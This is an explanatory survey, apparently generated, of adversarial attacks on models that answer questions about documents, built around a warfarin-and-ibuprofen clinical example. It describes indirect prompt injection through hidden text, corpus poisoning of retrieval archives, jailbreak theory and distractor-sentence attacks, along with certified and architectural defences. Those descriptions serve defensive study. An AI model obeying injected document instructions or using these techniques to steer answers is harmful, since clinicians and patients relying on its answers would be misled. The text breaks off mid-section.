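# Adversarial prompts against models that answer questions about documents: attacks, defences and evidence

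## How a model answers a question about a document, and where an attacker can intervene

Adversarial prompts are inputs that someone writes or alters to make a machine-learning model give an output it would not otherwise give. They are a particular problem for models that answer questions about documents, because these models read a lot of material that neither their developer nor their user wrote, such as suppliers' invoices, letters from other hospitals, web pages and passages from a shared archive. Anyone who can write part of that material may be able to steer the answer. The harm from a wrong answer ranges from nuisance to injury, depending on the document. Documents are *safety-critical* if a wrong answer about them can injure someone, as with patient records, drug guidelines and maintenance manuals.

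### What the model computes

A *query-conditioned model* is one whose output depends on a question or instruction in ordinary language, the *query*, as well as on the material it reads. It estimates

P(answer | document, query)

which is the probability of each possible answer, given this document and this query. A person may type the query, or a developer may have fixed it long before, as when accounting software puts the same question about the amount due to every invoice that comes in.

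The model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, give the formula for models that read page images, and it has the same shape for plain text:

P(answer | document, query) = P(a₁ | d, q) × P(a₂ | a₁, d, q) × … × P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, d, q)

Here d is the document, q is the query and a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of the answer. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and, in the simplest set-up, outputs the most probable token. Each choice depends on the tokens already produced, so an answer that begins with "Yes" tends to stay affirmative. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes attacks that exploit this by forcing an affirmative opening.

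The formula has terms for the document and the query, but none for who wrote them. A language model also receives both as parts of a single sequence of tokens. NIST attributes many of the security vulnerabilities in such applications to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel.

### One question put to three systems

Suppose a clinician wants to know whether a patient may take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The right answer is no, because the patient's discharge note lists warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, and the hospital's guideline warns against combining the two due to the risk of bleeding.

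In the simplest system, the hospital's software joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the note, the guideline and the clinician's question into a single string of text. It passes this string to a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The model then continues the string with an answer.

If the note exists only as a scan, the hospital needs a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers call the task *document visual question answering*, or DocVQA. Some systems first convert the scan to text with optical character recognition, while others answer directly from the pixels. Pintore and colleagues study two models that work directly from pixels, Pix2Struct and Donut. Pix2Struct draws the question as a header across the top of the page image, while Donut takes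 the question as separate text. Both resize the page and normalise its pixel values. An encoder then turns the page into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder uses these to produce the answer. An attacker who tampers with pixels therefore needs changes that survive the resizing.

The third system is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Nobody hands the guideline to the model. A search component takes the clinician's query, looks through a collection of documents and passes on the passages that match best. If R(query, collection) stands for those passages, the model now estimates

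P(answer | note, R(query, collection), query)

and the query has acquired a second job, since it selects the evidence as well as asking the question. Real products mix the three designs freely, for instance by retrieving scanned pages.

### Where an attacker can write

The query is the most obvious place for an attacker to intervene. The attacker may write it, or may trick a user into including the attacker's text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes a web page that secretly adds text to whatever a visitor copies from it, so that the visitor pastes the attacker's words into a chatbot. The attacker can't change the query if the developer has fixed it in advance. Pintore and colleagues assume a fixed query, and their attacker can change only the pixels of the document page.

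An attacker can often reach the document itself more easily than it seems. A clinic's software, for example, will read any papers a patient brings from abroad or letters another clinic sends. The added text need not be visible to people. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions hidden from human visitors to a web page still affected Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, when a user opened it in the browser's sidebar to read that page. Encryption and integrity checks only guarantee that a file has not changed since its upload, so, as Pintore and colleagues point out, an attacker who alters the page before then passes every check.

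The last place an attacker can intervene is the collection of documents the system searches. An attacker who cannot change the patient's note may still be able to add a page to the archive from which the system fetches its guideline. The search for the clinician's question has to return that page, and the page then has to change the model's answer. On the open web, Greshake and colleagues expect attackers to get their pages retrieved using established search-engine optimisation techniques. Unlike a doctored note, which affects one patient, a planted guideline can affect every patient about whom someone asks that question.

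NIST uses the term *query access* for the ability to submit queries and *resource control* for the ability to modify anything the model will read at runtime. Resource control covers both the note and the archive, although the model will read a page planted in the archive only if a search retrieves it.

### Four kinds of attack, and a false sentence

Four terms recur in the literature. They overlap, because they sort attacks by different features.

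An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly, usually by optimisation, so that the model errs where a person would not. In the ibuprofen case, it would be a scan of the discharge note with many pixels made slightly too light or too dark. A nurse would still read "warfarin", but the model would answer that ibuprofen is fine. The attacker finds these changes by gradient-based search, which uses the model's parameters to calculate which small changes affect the output most.

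*Prompt injection* is text that an attacker puts into a model's input to change its output. It is *direct* if the text is in the query and *indirect* if it is in a document. Here an attacker could make an indirect injection without any computation, by adding a line to the note, perhaps in white type, that tells the model to declare the drug safe.

A *jailbreak* is a query in which the user tries to make the model do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, someone on the ward might use the drug assistant to plan a poisoning. The attack doesn't use the discharge note or the guideline, and the user is the attacker instead of the victim.

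*Corpus poisoning* means adding or altering documents in a searchable collection so that the search returns them and they change the answer. For example, an attacker might add a forged guideline that permits ibuprofen with warfarin. If the guideline also contains an injected instruction, the attack is both corpus poisoning and prompt injection. NIST lists poisoning a RAG system's knowledge base among the techniques of indirect prompt injection. Adversarial examples can also overlap with injection. Pintore and colleagues note that their altered pages could make one model output hidden commands, which a second model downstream would then read.

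An attacker can also add a false sentence that looks like any other. For example, the attacker might write in the discharge note that the patient stopped taking warfarin last month. The sentence contains no instruction and no strange characters. The model reasons correctly from it and gives an answer that may cause a haemorrhage. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) describes a large test of this kind, in which researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real discharge summaries. One recommendation was that a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk.

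Whether this is prompt injection depends on the definition. It counts under the wide definition above, since an attacker put text into the input to change the output. A narrower definition, in which injection means that the model treats data as instructions, excludes it because the model treated the sentence as a fact about the patient. A filter that looks for instructions in documents will therefore miss the sentence, and even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop it. The sentence also doesn't fit the definition of an adversarial example, since a doctor who trusted the note would make the same mistake. Catching it requires checking the claim against another source, such as the pharmacy record.

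### Where the idea of prompt injection came from

The narrower view makes more sense given its history. Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) that it reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and made its report public on 22 September. By then others had found it. On 11 September Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. He asked it to translate a text into French, and the text contained an instruction to drop the translation and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, and did so again when he added a warning that the text might contain such tricks.

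Willison (2022) described these experiments a day later in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and proposed the name "prompt injection". He took it from SQL injection, an old fault in software that uses databases. A program with this fault inserts the user's text directly into a database command, so if a user types part of a command where a name is expected, the database executes it. The fix is to send the command and the user's text to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that this separation now looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

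In Goodside's experiments, the attacker wrote to the model directly. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues instead planted instructions in material that a system would later retrieve. They showed, on Bing Chat and on their own test applications built on GPT-4, that the model could then act against its user. One threat they describe is that the model gives an arbitrarily wrong summary of a document in a confident tone. Their demonstrations show that the attack is possible on those systems, but they do not report how often it succeeds.

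Sources disagree about how to define prompt injection and jailbreaking. In January 2024 Willison objected that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy had wrongly placed jailbreaking under prompt injection. In his view, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted and untrusted text. If it has not, an attack on the safety filters inside the model is jailbreaking. The 2025 edition of the taxonomy defines a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack" that aims to get round restrictions on output, but also lists jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in March 2026, first describes jailbreaking as an attempt to bypass a model's safety mechanisms and later as an attempt to gain access to its internal workings, which would be a different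 attack. It is therefore safer to compare studies by what the attacker wrote, and where, than by the label.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A *white-box* attacker knows the model's parameters and gradients, while a *black-box* attacker sees only its outputs or nothing at all, and there are many levels of access in between. NIST defends white-box tests as a way to examine a system against the worst case, but calls black-box attacks the most practical. White-box methods can also help a black-box attacker because attacks sometimes *transfer*, meaning that an input built on a model with public parameters also works against one with secret parameters.

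Pintore and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model, its preprocessing steps, the correct answer and the exact question that the system will ask. It is conceivable that an attacker would know the question in an invoice pipeline that always asks the same one, but much less so when a clinician phrases each question afresh.

An attacker may want one particular answer (a *targeted* attack) or any wrong answer (an *untargeted* attack). Pintore and colleagues call the untargeted version "Denial of Answer", by analogy with attacks that knock a website offline. On a hospital ward, the targeted version is usually more dangerous, because a clinician would notice gibberish but might well act on a fluent "yes". For a yes-or-no question the two are nearly the same, because there is only one wrong answer apart from an evasion.

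### Counting successes

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacked cases in which the attacker meets the goal. To interpret it, readers need to know what the goal is and which cases are in the denominator. *Clean accuracy*, the model's accuracy on unattacked inputs, matters for both the goal and the denominator.

In a hypothetical test, a model answers one question about a drug for each of 200 discharge notes. Before the attack, it answers 150 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 75%. After the attack, it answers 90 correctly, all of them among the original 150, so the attack has turned 60 right answers into wrong ones.

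| What counts as a success | Which cases are in the denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer became wrong | All 200 | 60/200 = 30% |
| A right answer became wrong | The 150 answered correctly before the attack | 60/150 = 40% |
| The answer is wrong after the attack | All 200 | 110/200 = 55% |

The 40% figure best measures the attack's effect because it counts only questions the model answered correctly before the attack. The 30% figure understates the effect because it also counts questions the model already got wrong. The 55% figure includes 50 errors that the attack did not cause, so an attack that did nothing would score 25% on this measure.

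Pintore and colleagues use that last way of counting. They treat an untargeted attack as successful whenever the answer differs from the true one, and they count over all their documents. Before any attack, Pix2Struct scored 51.27% on their invoices and Donut 41.14%. The scoring gives full marks for an exact answer and partial credit for a near miss, so the share of exact answers cannot have been higher than these scores. Averaged over the questions, at least 48.7% of Pix2Struct's answers and 58.9% of Donut's would therefore have counted as successful attacks on untouched pages. This problem hardly affects their targeted results, because the target answers were phrases such as "Try later", which a model is unlikely to give to a question about an invoice unless someone has tampered with the page.

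A success rate depends on more than the choice of denominator. In *SoK*, a review of 272 studies of prompt security that also reports its own tests, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a rate describes a combination of model, attack, defence, sample of cases and judge, rather than the attack alone. The judge decides whether an output counts as a success, and is often another model. When they had identical outputs judged again with different information about the behaviour in question, the rate changed. They also found that a low rate is not necessarily a sign of safety, because the model may have been too weak to carry out a disguised request. Their tests concern jailbreaks, but their argument does not depend on the attack being a jailbreak.

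Clean accuracy also shows whether a defence makes the model worse at answering ordinary questions. If a system refuses every question, attackers who want a "yes" have a success rate of zero, but the system is useless to the clinician. Hong and colleagues report less extreme cases, in which a defence reduced harmful outputs but also made the model worse at harmless tasks.

Studies of these attacks differ in what they can establish. A formal argument can establish what holds for every attack within a stated limit. An optimisation experiment can show that a damaging input exists for a particular model, while a test of a defence covers only the attacks the testers tried. Clinical simulations estimate how often a model goes wrong under conditions researchers set up. Only observing real documents and deployed systems can show what attackers do in practice.

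## Formal arguments: what can be proved about attacks and defences

In 2022, Willison hoped for a fix that would give a language model its instructions and data separately, as databases now receive theirs. Security researchers have since argued that current models do not allow such a fix. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to prove this in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, so its premises are worth checking one by one.

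### The argument from a single sequence

The argument concerns transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. It has four premises.

1. The model turns each token into a vector using one lookup table, so "stop" becomes the same vector whether the developer or an attacker wrote it.
2. Nothing marks a token's author in a way that an attacker cannot imitate. A token's position only gives its location, and the delimiters around a document are tokens too.
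3. Untrusted tokens feed into the model's decisions. Through *attention*, the step in which each position collects information from others, text from the document enters the internal states from which the model decides whether to refuse a request or call a tool.
4. Training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can write the same request in endlessly many ways, for instance in code or with gibberish attached.

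If the same vector can come from either author, no detector can always name the author from the vector. Pant and colleagues put a number on this. When trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible detector errs with probability

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of vectors and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the detector is wrong one time in a hundred. Since untrusted text also reaches the decisions, and training cannot cover every encoding, Pant and colleagues conclude that no safeguard inside the model can guarantee perfect behaviour.

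The weak step in the argument is the assumption that the model's representations of instructions and data overlap. For single words the overlap is obvious, because "the" occurs in both. But after a few layers, the vector for a word also reflects the words around it, and a model might in principle learn to keep the two kinds of text apart there. Pant and colleagues assume that it does not, citing attacks that work on real models. Those attacks are evidence only about the models tested, so they don't establish the assumption for every model anyone could train.

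The conclusion is that nobody can guarantee a model will always make the same decisions about refusals, tools and memory when two versions of the untrusted text have the same meaning. This is also a narrower claim than "prompt injection is unavoidable". The false sentence about warfarin changes the meaning of the note, so a model could meet this condition in full and still tell the clinician that ibuprofen is fine.

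The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar view in December 2025 without a theorem, in David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's values separately, which works because a database engine already handles the two differently. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no existing boundary between instructions and data for a developer to enforce. David C concludes that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", adapting "confused deputy", the security term for a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

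This is a good reason not to rely on the model as a security boundary. It doesn't show how large the risk is, because a model is confusable whether it follows one injected instruction in a million or one in two.

### Replies from training, filtering and encoding

One reply is that training can teach a model to separate instructions from data well enough. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced the first numerical measure of this ability and applied it to nine models. Neither better prompts nor fine-tuning produced a model that separated the two reliably and remained useful. Later models may well do better, but a better score would only mean a lower error rate on the examples tested, which would not refute the fourth premise.

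Another defence is to put a filter in front of the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, for some models, no filter with less computing power than the model can catch every prompt that leads to harmful output. The proof uses a model constructed for the purpose, whose behaviour the paper describes as possibly contrived. The result therefore rules out a guarantee that such filters work for every model, but it does not show that they must fail on any model in use.

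Changing the encoding is more promising because it directly targets the proof's first premise. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors of data tokens, so that "stop" in a document no longer has the same vector as "stop" in an instruction. The surrounding software applies the rotation, so an attacker cannot forge it by typing. The paper reports better separation of instructions and data without any special safety training, but this improvement is measured, not proved. The proof's third premise still holds, because the rotated vectors enter the same attention steps as the instructions and can influence every decision.

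Pant and colleagues exempt three kinds of system from their theorem. The first processes trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders connected only by a restricted interface. The second blocks attention from untrusted text to the parts that make decisions. The third, which includes designs such as CaMeL (described below), leaves decisions about tools to a program outside the model.

### A theorem about jailbreaks

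Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask a different question: whether training can make bad behaviour so rare that no prompt will bring it back. They score each sentence for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 to +1, and treat the model's output as a mixture of two components:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before anyone has typed a prompt. The theorem needs three assumptions:

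- α is greater than zero, however small.
- P₋ has an average score of γ or lower after every possible prompt, where γ is a negative number.
- The components remain distinguishable. Each further sentence drawn from P₋ is, on average, more probable under P₋ than under P₊ by more than β on a logarithmic scale.

Then for any small ε there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score falls below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

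(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

This happens because a prompt changes the weights in the mixture. Each sentence typical of P₋ makes it more probable that the text comes from P₋, and enough of them outweigh its small starting weight, α. Suppose that α is about two in a billion, so that log 1/α is 20, and that β is 5. Both values lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.7, so five sentences are enough. Training that made the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer would add only 1.4 to the number of sentences the attacker needs.

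They prove similar results for common safeguards. If the developer puts a well-behaved system prompt first, the attacker's prompt has to grow roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. If the system generates n answers and picks the best-behaved one, the attacker needs (log n)/β more sentences. In the example, choosing among 100 answers adds less than one sentence to the attack.

Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it in place of P₋, because nobody can extract P₋ itself from a model. Prompted with sentences sampled from this copy, the original model began to behave badly after roughly three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. A system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was five times as large after safety training as before it. From this they conjecture that safety training may make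 bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

The theorem has little bearing on the prompts that attackers of document systems would write, because the prompt it constructs is a run of openly ill-behaved sentences that anyone reading the page would notice. It does not show that a short hidden line in a discharge note will work. The formula gives a length that is sufficient under the assumptions, but shorter prompts may also succeed, so limiting prompt length does not by itself prove that a model is safe. If training removed a behaviour altogether, α would be zero and the theorem would not apply. The theorem also covers only the model's output, not a separate program that checks the answer.

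Most importantly for documents, a model that believes the false sentence about warfarin is not drawing on an ill-behaved component at all.

### Certifying a filter on the query

Proofs can also favour the defender, if the defender limits what the attacker may change. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, do this for jailbreaks in which the attacker adds a string of tokens to a harmful request. Their method, *erase-and-check*, uses a safety filter that labels a text harmful or safe. In the simplest case, where the added string comes at the end, it works as follows:

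1. Choose a maximum length d, for example 20 tokens.
2. Run the filter on the whole query.
3. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to d.
4. Reject the query if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

The guarantee holds because, if the attacker added at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original harmful request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, erase-and-check will reject the disguised query, whatever tokens the attacker added.

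The filter's accuracy on ordinary harmful requests is therefore a certified lower bound on the accuracy of the whole procedure under attack. Kumar and colleagues measured this accuracy at 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model they trained for the task. With d at 20, the procedure accepted 97% of safe queries with the Llama 2 filter and 98% with DistilBERT.

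The number of filter runs depends on where the attacker can add text. For a query of 100 tokens and d = 20, the procedure requires 21 runs if the additions come at the end, and nearly 2,000 if the added block can be anywhere. If the attacker can scatter the 20 tokens through the text, the procedure would have to check more than 10²⁰ versions, which is impossible in practice.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) revises the certificate for another defence, SmoothLLM, which changes random characters in several copies of the query and takes a majority vote over the results. The original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once a fixed number of its characters have changed. The 2025 paper assumes only that the attack then fails with high probability. The new guarantee is more believable, but it is probabilistic and relies on estimating that probability from known attacks. Erase-and-check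 needs no such estimate, because its guarantee assumes only a limit on the length of the added text.

Neither certificate carries over well to documents. Erase-and-check protects against harmless-looking noise added to a harmful request. In an indirect injection, the harm is in the added text, not the request, so erasing the addition only recovers an innocent text. Kumar and colleagues also don't certify against attacks that make a safe query look harmful, reasonably saying that no user would want this. But someone who plants text in a patient's note is not the user, and might be content for the system to refuse every question about that patient.

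### A vote among passages

A system that retrieves several passages can check them against one another. Suppose a search returns ten passages on whether patients on warfarin may take ibuprofen. The model answers the question from each passage separately. It answers "no" from seven and "yes" from three, so the system reports the majority answer, "no".

An attacker who replaces a "no" passage with a forged one moves one vote from "no" to "yes", so the margin shrinks by two. k replacements shrink it by at most 2k, so the answer is safe if the original margin is greater than 2k. Here the margin is 4. One replacement gives 6 to 4 at worst, and the answer survives. Two replacements can give 5 to 5, so the guarantee no longer holds. The content of the forged passages doesn't matter, because each has only one vote.

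The RobustRAG system in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is built on a vote like this, but the attacker adds k passages, which push the lowest-ranked k out of the top ten. The system counts the votes of the passages that must remain and certifies the answer if the margin among them exceeds k. In the example, if two added passages push out two "no" votes, the remaining vote is 5 to 3, and a margin of 2 is not enough. If they push out one "no" and one "yes", the remaining vote is 6 to 2 and the answer is certified. An attacker who can choose which passages to replace is therefore more dangerous than one who can only add some.

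Voting works for multiple-choice questions but is harder with free text, because "avoid it" and "not recommended with warfarin" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two methods for handling free text.

The keyword method extracts the keywords from each separate answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It discards the rare ones and asks the model to answer the question from the remaining keywords, without showing it any passages. In the short-answer tests, a keyword had to appear in 20% of the answers or in three answers, whichever was fewer. With ten answers the threshold is two, so the method discards a word that occurs only in the forged passage. If only five passages yield an answer, the threshold falls to one and the method keeps the forged word.

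To certify a result, Xiang and colleagues work out which keywords the attacker could raise above the threshold. They run the model on every possible combination of those keywords and record the worst answer. If there are more than 15 such keywords, they count the question as unprotected.

The other method chooses each token by adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to each candidate when it reads each passage separately. One passage can add at most 1 to any candidate's total, so a malicious passage cannot overturn a large enough lead. In long answers, when the lead is small, the system uses the token the model would have predicted without any passages.

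Xiang and colleagues tested the system on 100 questions from each question-answering dataset and on 50 requests for biographies, with ten passages of which one was malicious. These are their results for Llama 2 7B, using majority voting for multiple choice and the keyword method elsewhere:

| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
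| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The certified column shows, for instance, that for 34% of the short-answer RealtimeQA questions the answer stays correct whatever the malicious passage contains. RobustRAG lowers clean accuracy slightly on questions and more on long texts. The largest drop on questions was 7 percentage points, for Mistral-7B with the token method. Reading the passages in groups of three removed that drop but lowered the certified accuracy. RobustRAG also took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG, and *GuardRAG* (2026) describes such overhead as a common drawback of defences that assess or combine evidence.

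Certified accuracy can be far lower than the accuracy measured in tests. Mistral-7B with the keyword method had a certified accuracy of 38% on RealtimeQA's short answers, but it answered 72% correctly under the two attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried. Its accuracy against the best possible attack lies between those figures.

The guarantee no longer holds when there are as many malicious passages as useful ones. With five of the ten passages malicious, certified accuracy was zero. Xiang and colleagues leave the search step to other defences, so an attacker who can fill the results with forged pages, as attackers try to do in later experiments on poisoned collections, defeats the vote. They also leave to future work questions that combine several passages, such as the ibuprofen question, which needs both the rule from the guideline and the mention of warfarin in the discharge note. A hospital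 could hold a vote among ten guidelines, but it has only one discharge note for this admission, so voting can't protect against a malicious note.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) provides a different kind of certificate, an upper limit on how far poisoned passages can shift the meaning of the retrieved evidence. It does not cover prompt injection. This limit is weaker than a guarantee of the right answer, since "safe with warfarin" and "unsafe with warfarin" may be close together on such a scale.

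### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some designs assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong text and restrict what can happen next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) applies this approach to *agents*, systems in which a model can call tools such as email or a database. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. According to the paper, general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so it proposes agents with narrower tasks.

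CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses one component to write a short program that specifies which tools to call and another to process the documents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an interpreter that runs the program, records which values each result depends on, and checks a policy before every tool call. Text injected into a document can therefore corrupt a value, but it cannot add a step to the plan. A later extension, multi-CaMeL, keeps the same separation when several agents pass work to one another. The guarantee depends on the interpreter working correctly, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the plans use a restricted form of Python, with inherited features that make it hard to prove where information can flow.

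*Information-flow control* is the older technique behind this. Every piece of data has a label, and anything computed from it inherits the most restrictive label among its sources. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique in a Microsoft system called FIDES. One label records whether data is trusted and another records who may read it. A basic version would soon be unable to do much, because a single outside email in the conversation makes everything after it untrusted. FIDES instead stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. If the contents must be read, a second model without access to tools reads them and stores its answer in another variable.

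Suppose a clinician asks the assistant to summarise an outside letter and send the summary to a colleague. The planner can choose the tool and the recipient from the clinician's request alone. The letter affects the text of the summary, but it cannot redirect the message to a stranger.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted injections. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injections. FIDES carried out 21 with its policies switched off and none with them on. The researchers made these counts themselves after inspecting the cases. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against the full system, but the researchers judged that these were not real breaches. They had also labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use, whereas a hospital would have to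 label its data correctly without knowing which fields an attacker would use.

The protection reduces the number of tasks completed. Without attacks, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES with policies completed 50% (arithmetic means of the published figures for the four settings). The ordinary agent completed 42% under comparable policies. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent under those policies rose from 8 to 16 percentage points.

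None of this protects the answer to a question. Costa and colleagues treat a reply to the user as inconsequential by default and check policies only before tool calls. They acknowledge that text in an email could still make the second model produce an empty summary. In the ibuprofen case, the plan is to fetch the note and the guideline, put the question to the reading model and display its answer. A false sentence about warfarin doesn't change any of these steps or violate a policy, so the clinician still sees the answer "yes".

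FIDES can also restrict the reading model to answering yes or no. A policy may then let that answer influence an action, on the grounds that an attacker controls only one bit of information. This limit is sensible when the danger is an injected instruction, but it doesn't protect the question about ibuprofen, where an attacker who controls that bit controls the whole answer.

A developer could also apply the policies to replies, so that only trusted data can influence what the system says. The system would then have to withhold every answer that draws on a letter from another hospital, even when the answer is true. It would still repeat a false sentence from the hospital's own records, because the labels record a text's source, not its accuracy.

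## Experiments that alter the question or the text

The proofs set limits on what an attacker can achieve in principle, but it takes experiments to find out how easily an attack succeeds against a particular model. Researchers began such experiments on question-answering systems in 2017, five years before Willison named prompt injection. At first they cared more about whether the systems understood what they read than about security.

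### Distracting sentences

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a phrase in the paragraph, and the systems of the time answered by selecting a phrase. Jia and Liang added one sentence to the end of the paragraph. This sentence resembled an answer to the question but was about something else, so the right answer stayed the same.

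When asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, the BiDAF system correctly selected "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the passage giving Jeff Dean's shirt number in an invented "Champ Bowl", and BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

Their main method, AddSent, produces such sentences in four steps:

1. Software changes the meaning of the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones.
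2. It picks a false answer of the same type as the true one, such as another person's name.
3. It turns the changed question and the false answer into a statement, using about 50 rules.
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the true answer.

AddSent then tests each approved sentence on the system and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. Jia and Liang compared it with three variants on four systems and 1,000 questions. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much the selected phrase overlaps with the right answer.

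| Method | What it adds | What it needs from the system | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Nothing | Nothing | 76 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words in any order | Probabilities of possible answers | 46 |
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence, picked at random | Nothing | 43 |
| AddSent | The most damaging approved sentence | Its answers | 31 |
| AddAny | Ten words in any order, including words from the question | Probabilities of possible answers | 7 |

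On a wider group of 16 systems, AddSent lowered the average score from 75.4 to 36.4. People's score fell less, from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent and to 89.2 under AddOneSent. Much of their drop under AddSent comes from taking the worst of several attempts, which also picks up ordinary mistakes.

In 96.6% of the cases where AddSent turned a system's right answer into a wrong one, the system took the wrong answer from the added sentence. Jia and Liang conclude that the systems were matching words instead of meanings. They call this *overstability*, where a system treats two sentences as equivalent even though a changed word gives them different meanings. Image classifiers usually have the opposite fault of reacting to tiny pixel changes that make no difference to a person.

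In the ibuprofen case, the equivalent would be a true sentence about someone else, for instance that the patient's brother takes ibuprofen for a sore back. Unlike the false sentence about warfarin, this would not stop a careful reader of the note from answering correctly.

Jia and Liang also retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with added sentences, and its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a few familiar names.

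### Words in the question that make no difference

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, left the material alone and examined the question. They used a technique called integrated gradients to estimate how much each word contributes to an answer:

contribution of word i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the probability of the answer, x represents the question as a set of numbers, and x′ represents an empty question. The formula adds up the effect of each word as the input changes gradually from the empty question to the real one. These contributions sum to the difference in the answer's probability between the two questions.

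One system that answered questions about photographs got 61.1% right. Asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, it correctly answered "very". It also answered "very" when "symmetrical" was changed to "spherical". When all words except "color" were deleted from every question, it kept more than half its accuracy. With no question at all, it still got about 27% right, just by giving a likely answer for the photograph.

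Mudrakarta and colleagues then wrote short opening phrases that add nothing to a question but contain words with large contributions. Three such phrases, used separately, lowered accuracy to between 31.7% and 35.5%. Accuracy was 19% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly with all three phrases. By the same measure, accuracy was 46.9% with three ordinary openings such as "tell me". Some of the fall to 19% therefore comes from trying three phrases, but most comes from the choice of words.

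The accuracy of a system that answered questions about tables fell from 33.5% to 3.3% under four such phrases, though the system was already weak. The technique also helped explain AddSent. Among 1,000 of Jia and Liang's added sentences, those that kept all the nouns and adjectives that mattered most to the system succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 37% for those missing one.

These failures do not require an attacker, since anyone who happened to start a question with one of those phrases would have been less likely to get a right answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues concede that their attacks may seem unrealistic, and they tested only one system for each task. But a system that ignores most of the words in a question is unsafe in a hospital, where "may the patient take" and "must the patient avoid" need opposite answers.

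### One string for many passages

AddSent needs a new sentence for every question. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a single string of words that would work on many passages. Their hypothetical attacker edits a web page to get a chosen answer to every question of some type, such as "new york" to every "where" question. They put the chosen answer in the string and searched for the best words to place around it.

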